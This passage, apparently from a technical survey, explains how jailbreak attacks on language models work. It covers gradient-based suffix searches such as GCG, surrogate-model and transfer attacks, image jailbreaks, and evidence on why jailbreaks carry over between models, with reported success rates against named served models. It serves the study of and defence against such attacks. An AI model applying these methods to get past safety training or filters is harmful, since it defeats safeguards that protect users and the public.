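Language models posed a different problem for gradient attacks because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace one token with another. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) found that ARCA, the best text attack of the time, made the chatbot Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases. The low rate could have meant that the model was robust or that the attack was weak.

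To find out which, Carlini and colleagues built test problems with known solutions. They searched by brute force for short token sequences that made the older model GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next token, then ran the attacks on the same problems. ARCA solved 11.1% of them, or 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. When an attack misses most of the solutions known to exist, its failure doesn't show that a model has none. They also attacked four models that accept images, where the gradient could guide small changes to pixels, and succeeded every time. They conjectured that a better text attack would work on language models too.

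A month later, a team that included two of the same researchers published one. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a suffix, a short run of tokens to place after it. The objective is to minimize

L(x) = −log p(y | x)

where x is the whole prompt including the suffix, and y is an opening phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. If the model gives this opening a probability of 0.001, the loss L is about 6.9, and if the probability rises to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. Zou and colleagues aimed at the opening because a harmful request has many possible answers, and a model that has begun by agreeing usually continues. The opening restates the request because otherwise a suffix could succeed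 just by changing the subject to something harmless.

The loss L replaces the score g used for the PDF files, and the fixed suffix length replaces d_max. The objective has no term for resemblance to legitimate samples, so the suffix doesn't have to read like ordinary text.

The number of neighbors is far larger than it was for PDF keywords. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 neighbors that differ by one token. To use the gradient, GCG represents each token as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the token present and 0 for all others. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how the loss would change if each other token took that place. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which can be wrong for a change as large as replacing a token, so GCG uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the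 model on a random sample of the shortlist, keeps the replacement with the lowest actual loss, and repeats the process.

In their main experiments, Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 model evaluations, in addition to computing the gradients. For someone who has downloaded the model, these evaluations need only computing time. Computing the gradients requires the weights because the calculation works backward through every layer. An attacker who saw only token probabilities could still measure each candidate's loss but couldn't use gradients to draw up the shortlist, and one who saw only the response text couldn't measure the loss directly either.

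When GCG searched for a separate suffix for each harmful request, it found one that worked for 99 of 100 requests on Vicuna-7B and 56 of 100 on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Some of the failed Llama searches probably missed a suffix that existed, because when Zou and colleagues searched for one suffix to use with 25 requests at once, it worked on 84% of 100 other requests to the same model.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that uses the same gradients. AutoPrompt picks one position in the suffix before looking for a replacement token, whereas GCG considers replacements at all positions together. With the same number of steps and candidates, AutoPrompt made the Llama model produce an exact harmful string in 3% of cases and GCG in 57%. Both attackers had the weights, and the difference came from this small change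 in the search rule. The suffixes that GCG found on open models also worked on some API-served models.

### White-box tests in 2025 and 2026

GCG is still a standard benchmark for attacks on language models, according to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), and researchers continue to find weaknesses in its search. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that GCG can miss promising suffixes because it always keeps the best candidate. Their method starts many short searches and continues only the promising ones, and they report that it succeeds more often in less time.

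A low success rate for GCG is therefore hard to interpret. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models with 0.5 billion, 1 billion and 20 billion parameters. The success rate on harmful requests, as judged by another language model, fell from 62.6% on the smallest model to 39.9% and then to 4.0% on the largest. The paper suggests that larger models are harder to search. But the attack ran for only 200 steps of 100 candidates, less than a tenth of the evaluations in the 2023 experiments. The three models also came from different developers, so size was not the only difference between them.

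Better algorithms have since succeeded much more often against models of that size and larger. AI agents now improve such algorithms, mostly by combining and tuning published methods. In *Claudini* (2026), the best existing method got 48% of a set of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter model. The best agent-improved method got 80% past it with the same amount of compute. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads, the success rates were 82% and 100%. A developer who had tested either model with only the earlier methods would have underestimated how often an attacker with perfect knowledge could succeed.

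Chen and colleagues measured how much individual choices in an algorithm matter. Their target was Llama-3-8B-Instruct behind a filter that looks for unnatural text. The attacker had full knowledge of both, and each version of the attack had at most 100 steps to find suffixes for 50 harmful requests:

| Change to the attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 88.0% |
| Use gradients to choose candidates | 42.7% |
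| Start from the same suffix for every request | 36.0% |
| Split the text into different tokens in the search and the final test | 9.3% |
| Ignore the filter during the search | 8.0% |

The unchanged attack reached 99.3% with 500 steps. It improves on GCG partly by leaving out the gradient, which is unreliable when a defense contains operations whose outputs don't change smoothly. The attack still benefits from white-box access because the attacker can run the complete defended system and measure the loss for every candidate.

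Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, likewise call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Their own gradient attack still succeeded 96% of the time against one defense, which adds optimized instructions to the prompt. They also found that human attackers with limited information could outperform automated attacks. This is consistent with the worst-case argument, because a fully informed attacker could try the same prompts.

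How informative a white-box test is also depends on the kind of defense. Chen and colleagues ran their full attack on three models, each without a defense and with four deterministic defenses. Robustness was 0% in every case but one, where it was 2%. They counted any response without typical refusal phrases as a successful attack, which probably exaggerates the harm. Tan and colleagues found that this method gave a success rate of 93.3% on their smallest model, compared with 62.6% under the stricter judge. Even so, Chen and colleagues' attack stopped nearly all refusals.

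The same attack left robustness between 62% and 88% against three defenses that randomly alter the prompt before the model reads it. Chen and colleagues don't accept these figures as evidence of real robustness. They argue that the randomness obstructs the search, as stochastic gradients did with image classifiers, and that a 20-token suffix is long enough to change what a request appears to mean.

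They therefore proved that no attack can succeed if it changes fewer than a certain number of tokens. The proof applies to a safety detector that averages its verdict over many randomly altered copies of a prompt. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. For one based on Llama-3-8B, it covered 6.41 when the attacker could change only the suffix. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows and whatever algorithm they use, but it covers far fewer tokens than the 20 in the suffix attacks.

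## Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights can't compute its gradients or try thousands of prompts on a private copy. But they can do both with a different model and hope that the results carry over. This is called a surrogate attack, and it has three steps:

1. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate.
2. They attack the surrogate with full knowledge of it, for example with GCG.
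3. They send the finished inputs to the target.

These inputs transfer when they also work on the target. Researchers measure transfer in different ways. Suppose an attacker prepares one prompt for each of 100 harmful requests, 50 work on the surrogate, and 20 of those also work on the target. The transfer rate is 20% of all requests, or 40% of the prompts that worked on the surrogate. If the target would have answered 8 of the 100 requests without any attack, the attack added between 12 and 20 successes, depending on how many of those 8 requests are among the 20 that succeeded.

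### Where the surrogate comes from

| Surrogate | What the attacker needs | Queries to the target before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on similar data | Labelled examples of the same task | None |
| Trained on the target's answers | A few sample inputs and access to the target | Hundreds or thousands |
| Downloaded | A suitable open-weight model | None |

Šrndić and Laskov trained surrogates on similar data when they attacked PDFrate with substitute files. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) assume the same kind of attacker. This attacker knows the features but not the training data or the type of classifier, and can't query the target. They call this case black-box, but in the tuple notation it is (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), the surrogate-learner case.

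An attacker who trains a surrogate model on the target's answers doesn't need labelled data, because the target supplies the labels. Biggio and colleagues combined the two methods in their 2013 attack on PDF detectors.

Downloading a surrogate takes the least work, but the attacker has to accept whatever resemblance to the target already exists. The surrogate may resemble the target because it was trained on the target's answers. Vicuna, for example, was trained on ChatGPT's responses, so people who download it get a partial imitation of ChatGPT without querying ChatGPT themselves.

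### Learning from the target's answers

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues (2016) attacked image classifiers hosted by other companies. They used only hard-label feedback, which for a picture of a handwritten digit is just the digit the classifier predicts.

The obvious way to copy such a classifier is to ask it about every possible image, but there are far too many. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing images by adding random noise, and the surrogates failed to learn. They had more success when the surrogate chose the next questions:

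1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Ask the target to label them, and train a surrogate on the answers.
3. Make a changed copy of each image, add the copies to the set, and return to step 2.

The changed copy of an image x is

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇F(x))

where F is the surrogate's output for the label that the target gave to x. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount λ. These are directions in which the surrogate's output changes quickly, and more labels there help it to learn where the target's decision boundaries lie.

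The surrogate's training set doubles in every round, so an attacker who starts with n images and runs ρ rounds needs n · 2^ρ queries. Starting with 100 images takes 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To slow this growth, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) introduced a version that copies only 400 randomly chosen images per round after the third. This version also reverses the direction of the changes made to the copies every few rounds.

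Papernot and colleagues first attacked a neural network hosted by MetaMind, a deep-learning service, which misclassified 84.24% of the altered images. Amazon and Google hosted the next two targets, and the researchers didn't know what kind of classifier either company used. After 800 queries, Google's classifier misclassified 88.94% of the altered images. *Transferability in Machine Learning* gives the following rates for Amazon's:

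| Queries to Amazon | Neural-network surrogate | Logistic-regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% |
| 2,000, with the slower-growing set | 95.68% | 95.83% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% |

Amazon's classifier got about 8% of images wrong without an attack. The researchers later worked out that it used logistic regression, a linear method, which may be why a surrogate of the same type did so well with only 800 queries.

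The surrogates did not have to match their targets closely. In tests on the researchers' own classifiers, neural-network surrogates agreed with four types of target on about 77% to 83% of ordinary images, and with a fifth type, a decision tree, on only about 48%.

These were easy targets in one respect, because each service had trained its classifier on a standard collection of digits that the researchers uploaded. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that Google intended the service tested here for customers' own data, whereas its Cloud Vision service ran a classifier that Google had trained on large amounts of its own data. The experiments show that an attacker can do without the training data, the algorithm and the weights, but not that 800 queries are enough to imitate a large commercial system.

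Attackers generally download an existing model to use as a surrogate for a leading language model, but a filter model that answers only "allow" or "block" is much more like the classifiers that Papernot and colleagues copied.

### What makes an attack transfer

Demontis and colleagues found three factors that affect transfer: how sensitive the target is to changes in its input, how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's, and how much the surrogate's loss varies. The first two follow from a short calculation.

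Let the loss measure how wrong the target's answer is, so that the attacker wants to raise it. Write v for the gradient of the target's loss and v̂ for the gradient of the surrogate's. The attacker can compute only v̂, and takes a step of length ε in that direction. For a small step, the target's loss rises by about

ε (v · v̂) / |v̂| = ε |v| cos θ

Here v · v̂ is the sum of the products of matching entries, |v| is the length of v, and θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's weights would step along v and raise the loss by ε|v|, the largest increase possible for a step of this length. The surrogate attack raises the loss by cos θ times that amount.

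If a target has two features and gradient v = (3, 4), which has length 5, then a step of length 1 along v raises the loss by 5.

- If the surrogate's gradient is (4, 3), the sum of products is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Dividing by the surrogate gradient's length, which is also 5, gives a rise of 4.8. The attacker keeps 96% of the best possible effect.
- If the surrogate's gradient is (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0. The step has no effect on the target, although it raises the surrogate's own loss by 5.

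The length of the target's gradient v matters separately from its direction. If v were (0.3, 0.4), a step of length 1 along (4, 3) would still achieve 96% of the largest possible increase in loss, but the loss would rise by only 0.48. A target whose loss changes little under any small change to the input is hard to attack even with a perfectly aligned surrogate.

The third factor is the search for an attack on the surrogate. A complex surrogate can have a loss with many small peaks that other models don't share, and an attack that climbs one of them succeeds on the surrogate but fails on the target. In experiments on handwritten digits, faces and the Android apps that Drebin classifies, Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates often work better, because their losses tend to be smoother. Pushing an input well past the surrogate's boundary, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2013,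 also helps, because the target's boundary may lie a little further on.

The formula is an approximation for small changes, and a defense can make it misleading. The thermometer-coding defense gave attackers almost no useful gradient, yet images prepared on another model still fooled the defended model. Replacing a token is a large change, so for language models the formula helps explain why direction matters but can't predict a success rate.

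### GCG against served models in 2023

To make GCG's suffixes transfer, Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that worked on several open models at once. They added up the losses for 25 harmful requests on two sizes of Vicuna, ran the search twice, and got two suffixes. A third search also included two sizes of Guanaco, another open model. They then added the suffixes to 388 other requests and sent them to five served models, with these success rates:

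| What they sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The request and an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
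| Each of these four suffixes in turn, until one worked | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The often-quoted last row describes an attacker who gets up to four attempts at each request and reads the answers to know when to stop. PaLM 2 had even more chances to fail because Zou and colleagues collected eight responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. The row for the better Vicuna suffix also depends on the target's answers, since an attacker who had never queried GPT-4 wouldn't know which of the two suffixes to send.

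The single suffix optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco is closer to a pure surrogate attack. It worked on 29% to 47% of requests for four of the targets and almost never on Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses.

When the search used all four open models, the suffix's success against the served models rose for roughly the first half of the 500 steps and then began to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates kept improving. The suffix was overfitting to those four models, much like the attacks Demontis and colleagues describe on complex surrogates.

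One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the reworded requests succeeded. With this step, the attack used feedback from the target as well as a surrogate.

### Suffixes that did not transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the suffix searches on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco and tested the suffixes on a wider range of open models. They made three suffixes for each combination to see how much the result depended on chance. Zou and colleagues had judged success by searching for fixed phrases. Meade and colleagues call that method brittle and instead used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize harmful content. They reported only the increase in harmful responses over the same requests without a suffix.

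The suffixes worked on some models, such as MPT-7B-Chat, but produced no average increase in attack success on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling-7B. All three had undergone preference training, which uses ratings of responses. Models trained only to imitate example responses were much easier to attack, even when they refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably.

Meade and colleagues then searched for suffixes on six preference-trained models. These suffixes didn't transfer consistently either, even between the two sizes of Llama 2. But these results are weaker evidence about transfer, because the suffixes often failed on the surrogate itself. Those made for Llama-2-13B-Chat increased its harmful responses by an average of only 4 percentage points. The Vicuna suffixes are better evidence, since GCG worked well on Vicuna and the suffixes still failed on other models.

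The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, not that no such suffixes exist. This unreliability may not matter to an attacker who needs one success against one vulnerable model, but it should concern a researcher who tests a defense with a single transferred suffix.

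*HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark for automated jailbreaks, treats GCG as several attacks, which makes such results easier to compare. One version makes a single suffix for many requests to one model. Another, GCG-Transfer, searches on several models at once for prompts to use on other models. The first version's success rate assumes an attacker who has the target's weights, so it can't be used as a transfer rate. *HarmBench* also tests the transfer of prompts that another method developed by querying GPT-4, so the surrogate may itself be a model served through an API.

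### Transfer through images

Many current models accept images as well as text. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models and found that image jailbreaks almost never transferred between them. They had expected transfer because gradient attacks work well on images and altered images had often transferred between classifiers.

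Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, usually after fewer than 500 search steps, and worked across many requests. The images had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared the same image-processing component or the same language model. Images made for eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that image attacks transferred only between near-copies of a model. They tested models that started from identical parameters and differed only in some additional training data. An image made for one raised the others' score for harmful and helpful responses from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. When they used eight close relatives of a target as surrogates, the image usually worked almost as well on the target as a direct attack, but it failed on a relative that had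 gone through an extra stage of training.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Models with similar training can answer the same text similarly but represent it differently internally. A text attack changes the input that the models share. An image attack behaves more like direct tampering with the language model's internal numbers, because a component converts the image into those numbers.

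They illustrate this with two networks that give identical outputs for every input:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the internal representation of the input, a list of H numbers, and w is the list of weights that turns it into an output. The second network rotates both the representation and w in the same way, so any change to x affects both networks equally. But if an attacker finds the best change to the first network's φ(x) and adds it to the second network's representation, the change keeps only a fraction cos θ of its effect, where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version. The calculation by Demontis and colleagues has the same kind of fraction. For a random rotation, its average size is about √(2/(πH)), or 0.012 when H = 4,096. The attack would typically lose about 99% of its effect, and half the time it would push in the wrong direction.

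Real models differ by more than a random rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also tested the idea directly. They optimized soft prompts, which are lists of numbers fed to a language model in place of tokens, but these mostly failed on other models. They then created text suffixes using pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others, without any image. A single suffix could succeed every time on one model and never on another. This supports the claim that text can transfer where images don't, but a suffix's success on one model is weak evidence that it will work on the next.

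More recent work has produced images that transfer to a served model. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) adds a term to the search that approximates when models refuse and when their responses are harmful, which favors images likely to work on several models. Images made this way on an open model got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also one of the two weaker models in FAR.AI's test. Schaeffer and colleagues had not claimed that such images couldn't exist.

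### Served models in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* introduced an interview with the security researcher Matt Fredrikson by mentioning jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems." The introduction does not name the study or the systems. Fredrikson helped develop GCG, and its 2023 results fit the description, so they are the most likely source. If so, the frontier systems were GPT-4 and its contemporaries.

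GCG's own suffixes now transfer poorly. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took prompts that had worked on the open model Qwen3-8B and sent them to two served models released in 2025:

| Method used on Qwen3-8B | Success on o4-mini | Success on Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| AutoDAN | 16.0% | 14.7% |
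| PAIR | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| H-CoT | 43.3% | 44.7% |
| AutoRAN | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| The paper's own method | 64.0% | 71.3% |

Every row used the same surrogate, so the low GCG figures do not mean that surrogate attacks in general have stopped working. PAIR uses a language model to rewrite prompts, and the last three methods target models that reason before they answer. A persuasively presented request is more likely to affect many models than a strange string of tokens, which may exploit a quirk of one model.

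In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found lower but still substantial success rates with another open surrogate, Qwen2.5-14B. They started with prompts from a model they had trained to write jailbreaks, optimized the internal numerical representations of those prompts, and converted the results back into text. In a separate test, the conversion lowered the success rate from 37.1% to 30.3% on average. The conversion is necessary because served models accept text, not internal representations, and by the reasoning of Gupta and colleagues it should also help the attack transfer.

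The converted prompts succeeded on average 20.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% against GPT-4.1 and 36.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the open models in the same comparison, success rates ranged from 41.2% to 60.6%. Part of this success came from the starting prompts, which were already jailbreaks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the starting prompts worked 21.4% of the time and the converted prompts 41.2%. The comparison with starting prompts covers only open models, so it is unclear how much the optimization added against Claude or GPT-4.1.

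Wu and colleagues ran one search for prompts that stayed effective when slightly changed and another for prompts at points where the surrogate's behavior was most sensitive to change. The first search generally did better when they attacked a model directly, but as with GCG's later search steps, doing better on the surrogate did not mean transferring better. Prompts from the second search transferred better to every target. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rates were 16.1% for the first search and 25.5% for the second.

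The choice of surrogate can also matter. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) attacked served models that accept images and paired each with a similar open model, which in two cases came from the same developer. These pairs gave better results than random ones. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes a method that learns which known jailbreaks to use. It transferred well from small open models to larger ones in the same family, and sometimes to models from other developers. Meade and colleagues had found no such transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2, but they tested GCG suffixes.

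Some recent attacks use the surrogate only to choose queries for the target. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TriageFuzz, which uses an open model to estimate which words in a prompt are most likely to cause a refusal. It rewrites those parts, ranks the new versions by how likely they are to be refused, and sends promising ones to the target. With at most 25 queries per request, it succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4o and 94% of requests to GPT-3.5. Changing the surrogate altered the success rate by no more than 3%, which suggests that an attacker who can use the target's answers to correct the surrogate's mistakes doesn't need a close copy of the target.

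These rates are not transfer rates, because a pure surrogate attack sends prompts without learning from the responses. They also come from older models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the served models in the Qwen experiments date from 2025. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, below an estimated cost of $14,000. The test measured the cost of a reliable jailbreak by any method, so it doesn't give a transfer rate for either model. Given its results, though, success against GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence that the same prompts would work on the two newer models.

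## Similarity between models as implicit knowledge

By 2017, several papers had claimed to break machine-learning systems without any substantial knowledge of them, using only queries and answers. Biggio and Roli kept the name "zero knowledge" for this case but objected to taking it literally, because an attacker knows what task the system performs and can infer roughly what features it uses and what data it learned from. For example, an attacker who tries to disguise a malicious program by adding code that never runs won't fool a detector that watches what programs do while running, so the attacker needs some idea of what the detector examines to choose useful queries. The attacker can also guess the kind of training data, since a network that tells animal species apart must have learned from pictures of animals.

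The objection is stronger for language models because an attacker can obtain a model similar to the target. Anyone can download and fully inspect another transformer that was trained on public web text and went through refusal training. The attacker learns something about the target this way even if the provider has kept every secret.

### A prior over the knowledge tuple

The hats in Biggio and Roli's tuple don't show how good the attacker's estimates are. A prior, in the statistical sense, can express that. It gives a probability p(θ) to every combination θ of data, features, algorithm and parameters that the target might have. If s(x, θ) is the chance that input x succeeds against such a target, the attacker's best first attempt is the x that maximizes

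Σ s(x, θ) p(θ)

where the sum runs over all possible targets. With perfect knowledge, all the probability is on one θ. With literally no knowledge, the attacker would have no reason to prefer one input to another. Owning a similar model puts an attacker somewhere in between, because it makes some targets more probable than others.

For example, suppose that 10% of a large collection of jailbreaks work on the target, but 40% of those that work on the attacker's own model also work on the target. By first testing the collection on their own model, the attacker raises the chance that their first attempt on the target succeeds from 10% to 40%. If the two models failed independently, the chance would stay at 10%, even though the same tuple, (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ), describes both attackers.

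Some of this gain may come from the strength of the jailbreaks rather than the similarity between the two models. Strong jailbreaks work on far more models than weak ones, so testing on any model helps to find the strong ones. The distinction doesn't matter to the attacker, but it matters for explaining why jailbreaks transfer.

### Shared representations

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They combined 313 harmful requests with 33 jailbreak strategies and collected ten responses from each model to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts. Another language model scored how harmful and helpful the responses were.

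Angell and colleagues measured the similarity of two models using only harmless prompts. A model converts each prompt into a long list of numbers, called its representation. For each of 10,000 ordinary instructions, they found the 100 other instructions with the closest representations in each model. The similarity of the models is the number of neighbors the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. If two models share an average of 44 neighbors out of 100, their similarity is 44/(200 − 44), or 0.28.

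For each pair of models, they then tested how well a jailbreak's average score on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. The prediction was never poor for highly similar models, but it was sometimes good for dissimilar ones too, so similarity seems to be sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Similar models often come from the same developer and share much of their training, so this comparison can't show which shared factor matters. An attacker can't calculate this similarity for a served model, because the provider doesn't reveal its representations. They have to guess how similar the models are from what they know about how developers build them.

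### Web data and architecture

An attacker can expect two models trained on much the same web text to know the same languages, encodings and styles of role-play, which many jailbreaks rely on. Zou and colleagues suggested that models trained on similar sources might share some weaknesses, since their adversarial suffixes worked to some extent even on models that probably differed a lot in design and training.

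Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested the effect of shared data directly. They took 25 collections of pretraining data and, for each, three models with 1 billion parameters whose training differed only in its random seed, the number that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Chang and colleagues calculated how often each prompt avoided a refusal and correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise:

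| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the data | 0.779 |

Sharing the data raised the correlation by only 0.032, while sharing the run added another 0.173. The data had more influence on how often a model failed, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

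Jailbreak prompts transferred well even between the least related models in this experiment. Chang and colleagues found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked 92% as often on a model trained on other data. However, all 150 models had the same architecture and safety training, and any two models will agree to some extent because some jailbreaks are stronger than others. The finer details carried over less well, even between separate training runs on the same data. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of such pairs.

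Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with the original code, data and seed, but on their own hardware. The new models matched the original barely better than a model trained with a different seed did. An attacker who knows a spam filter's training data and algorithm can often reproduce its weights, but retraining a language model with the same code, data and seed may produce a model with noticeably different weaknesses. A stolen copy of the weights would therefore be much more useful for planning a jailbreak than a stolen training set.

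Knowing that the target is a transformer mainly helps an attacker choose which tools to prepare. Meade and colleagues note that GCG can run on any transformer, whatever its size or safety training, though it won't necessarily succeed. There is some evidence that finer details of the architecture matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they shared a base architecture, by 7.6 percentage points after allowing for other factors. Open models with the same architecture often start from the same weights, so this figure may partly reflect shared parameters.

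### Tokenizers and base models

A shared tokenizer makes an attack easier to prepare, because an attacker can add up GCG's gradients from several models only if the models use the same vocabulary. Meade and colleagues therefore couldn't combine Gemma or Starling with Llama 2. But the finished suffix is ordinary text, and Zou and colleagues found that suffixes also worked on models that split the same text into completely different tokens.

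A shared base model is much more informative. Many companies download an open-weight model and fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on their own data. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open chat models on five tasks each, including mathematics and programming, and attacked the results with GCG. Averaged over the eight groups, the success rates were:

| What the attacker had | Average success |
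|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model itself | 50% |
| Only the public model it came from | 22% |
| Neither, so the attacker used other models | 13% |

The success rates behind the last average varied widely. Suffixes from other models succeeded 40% of the time on the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, more often than suffixes from Llama-2-7B itself, but at most 22% of the time in the other seven groups. An attack designed for fine-tuned models succeeded 76% of the time on average with only the public model's weights. GCG had a lower success rate even with the fine-tuned model itself, so this is another case where a white-box test gave a result well below the worst case.

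An attacker may not know which base model a company used, but the model's behavior can reveal it. Chang and colleagues could tell which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from by looking at which jailbreaks worked on it. They were right every time with the full set of prompts and 98% of the time with 50 prompts chosen at random. Answers to harmless questions can also reveal a connection. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models.

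### Refusal training

Developers train models to refuse many of the same kinds of requests, and researchers have published preference data that anyone can reuse. An attacker can therefore guess which requests a new model will refuse and how it will word the refusal. Whether this helps the attacker find a jailbreak depends on whether the models also produce refusals in similar ways.

Earlier research had found a refusal direction in several open models. To calculate it, researchers take the average representation of a set of harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones:

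v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Adding v to the model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) used GCG to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models. The suffixes that also worked on other requests were mainly those that pushed the representation furthest away from v. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix would transfer between them.

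If other models have a comparable direction, a suffix that pushes hard against it in one model may do so in another. But Ball and colleagues also found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did on Llama. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain this difference. Llama was the harder of the two to jailbreak, which suggests that an attacker may do better to develop suffixes on a well-defended model than on an easy one. For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues averaged the transfer from each model to the other, so their main result can't show such differences.

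There is less evidence on shared preference data. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in part of their training with other public data, and models from the same pretraining run still resembled each other more than models from separate runs, by almost exactly the same margin as before. The effect of the pretraining run therefore did not depend on one set of safety examples, but this result doesn't show how much more alike two models become when their developers use the same set.

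### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. Zou and colleagues suspected that Vicuna's training explained GPT-3.5's vulnerability. This fits earlier findings that attacks on image classifiers often transfer better between a teacher and its student than between independent models. To test the idea, they proposed making similar students of Claude and GPT-4 and checking whether attacks on those models then succeeded more often. They did try suffixes made on Llama models that had learned from Claude's answers, and these did better than suffixes from other surrogates. But the reported success rate is an average over several served models, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from attacks on Claude.

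Angell and colleagues tested the conjecture more closely on open models. They trained each of three students on the responses of a teacher from another family to 52,000 harmless instructions. For example, they trained Qwen-2.5-14B on responses from Gemma-2-27B. They also mixed in 5,120 of each student's own refusals to keep it from losing its safety training.

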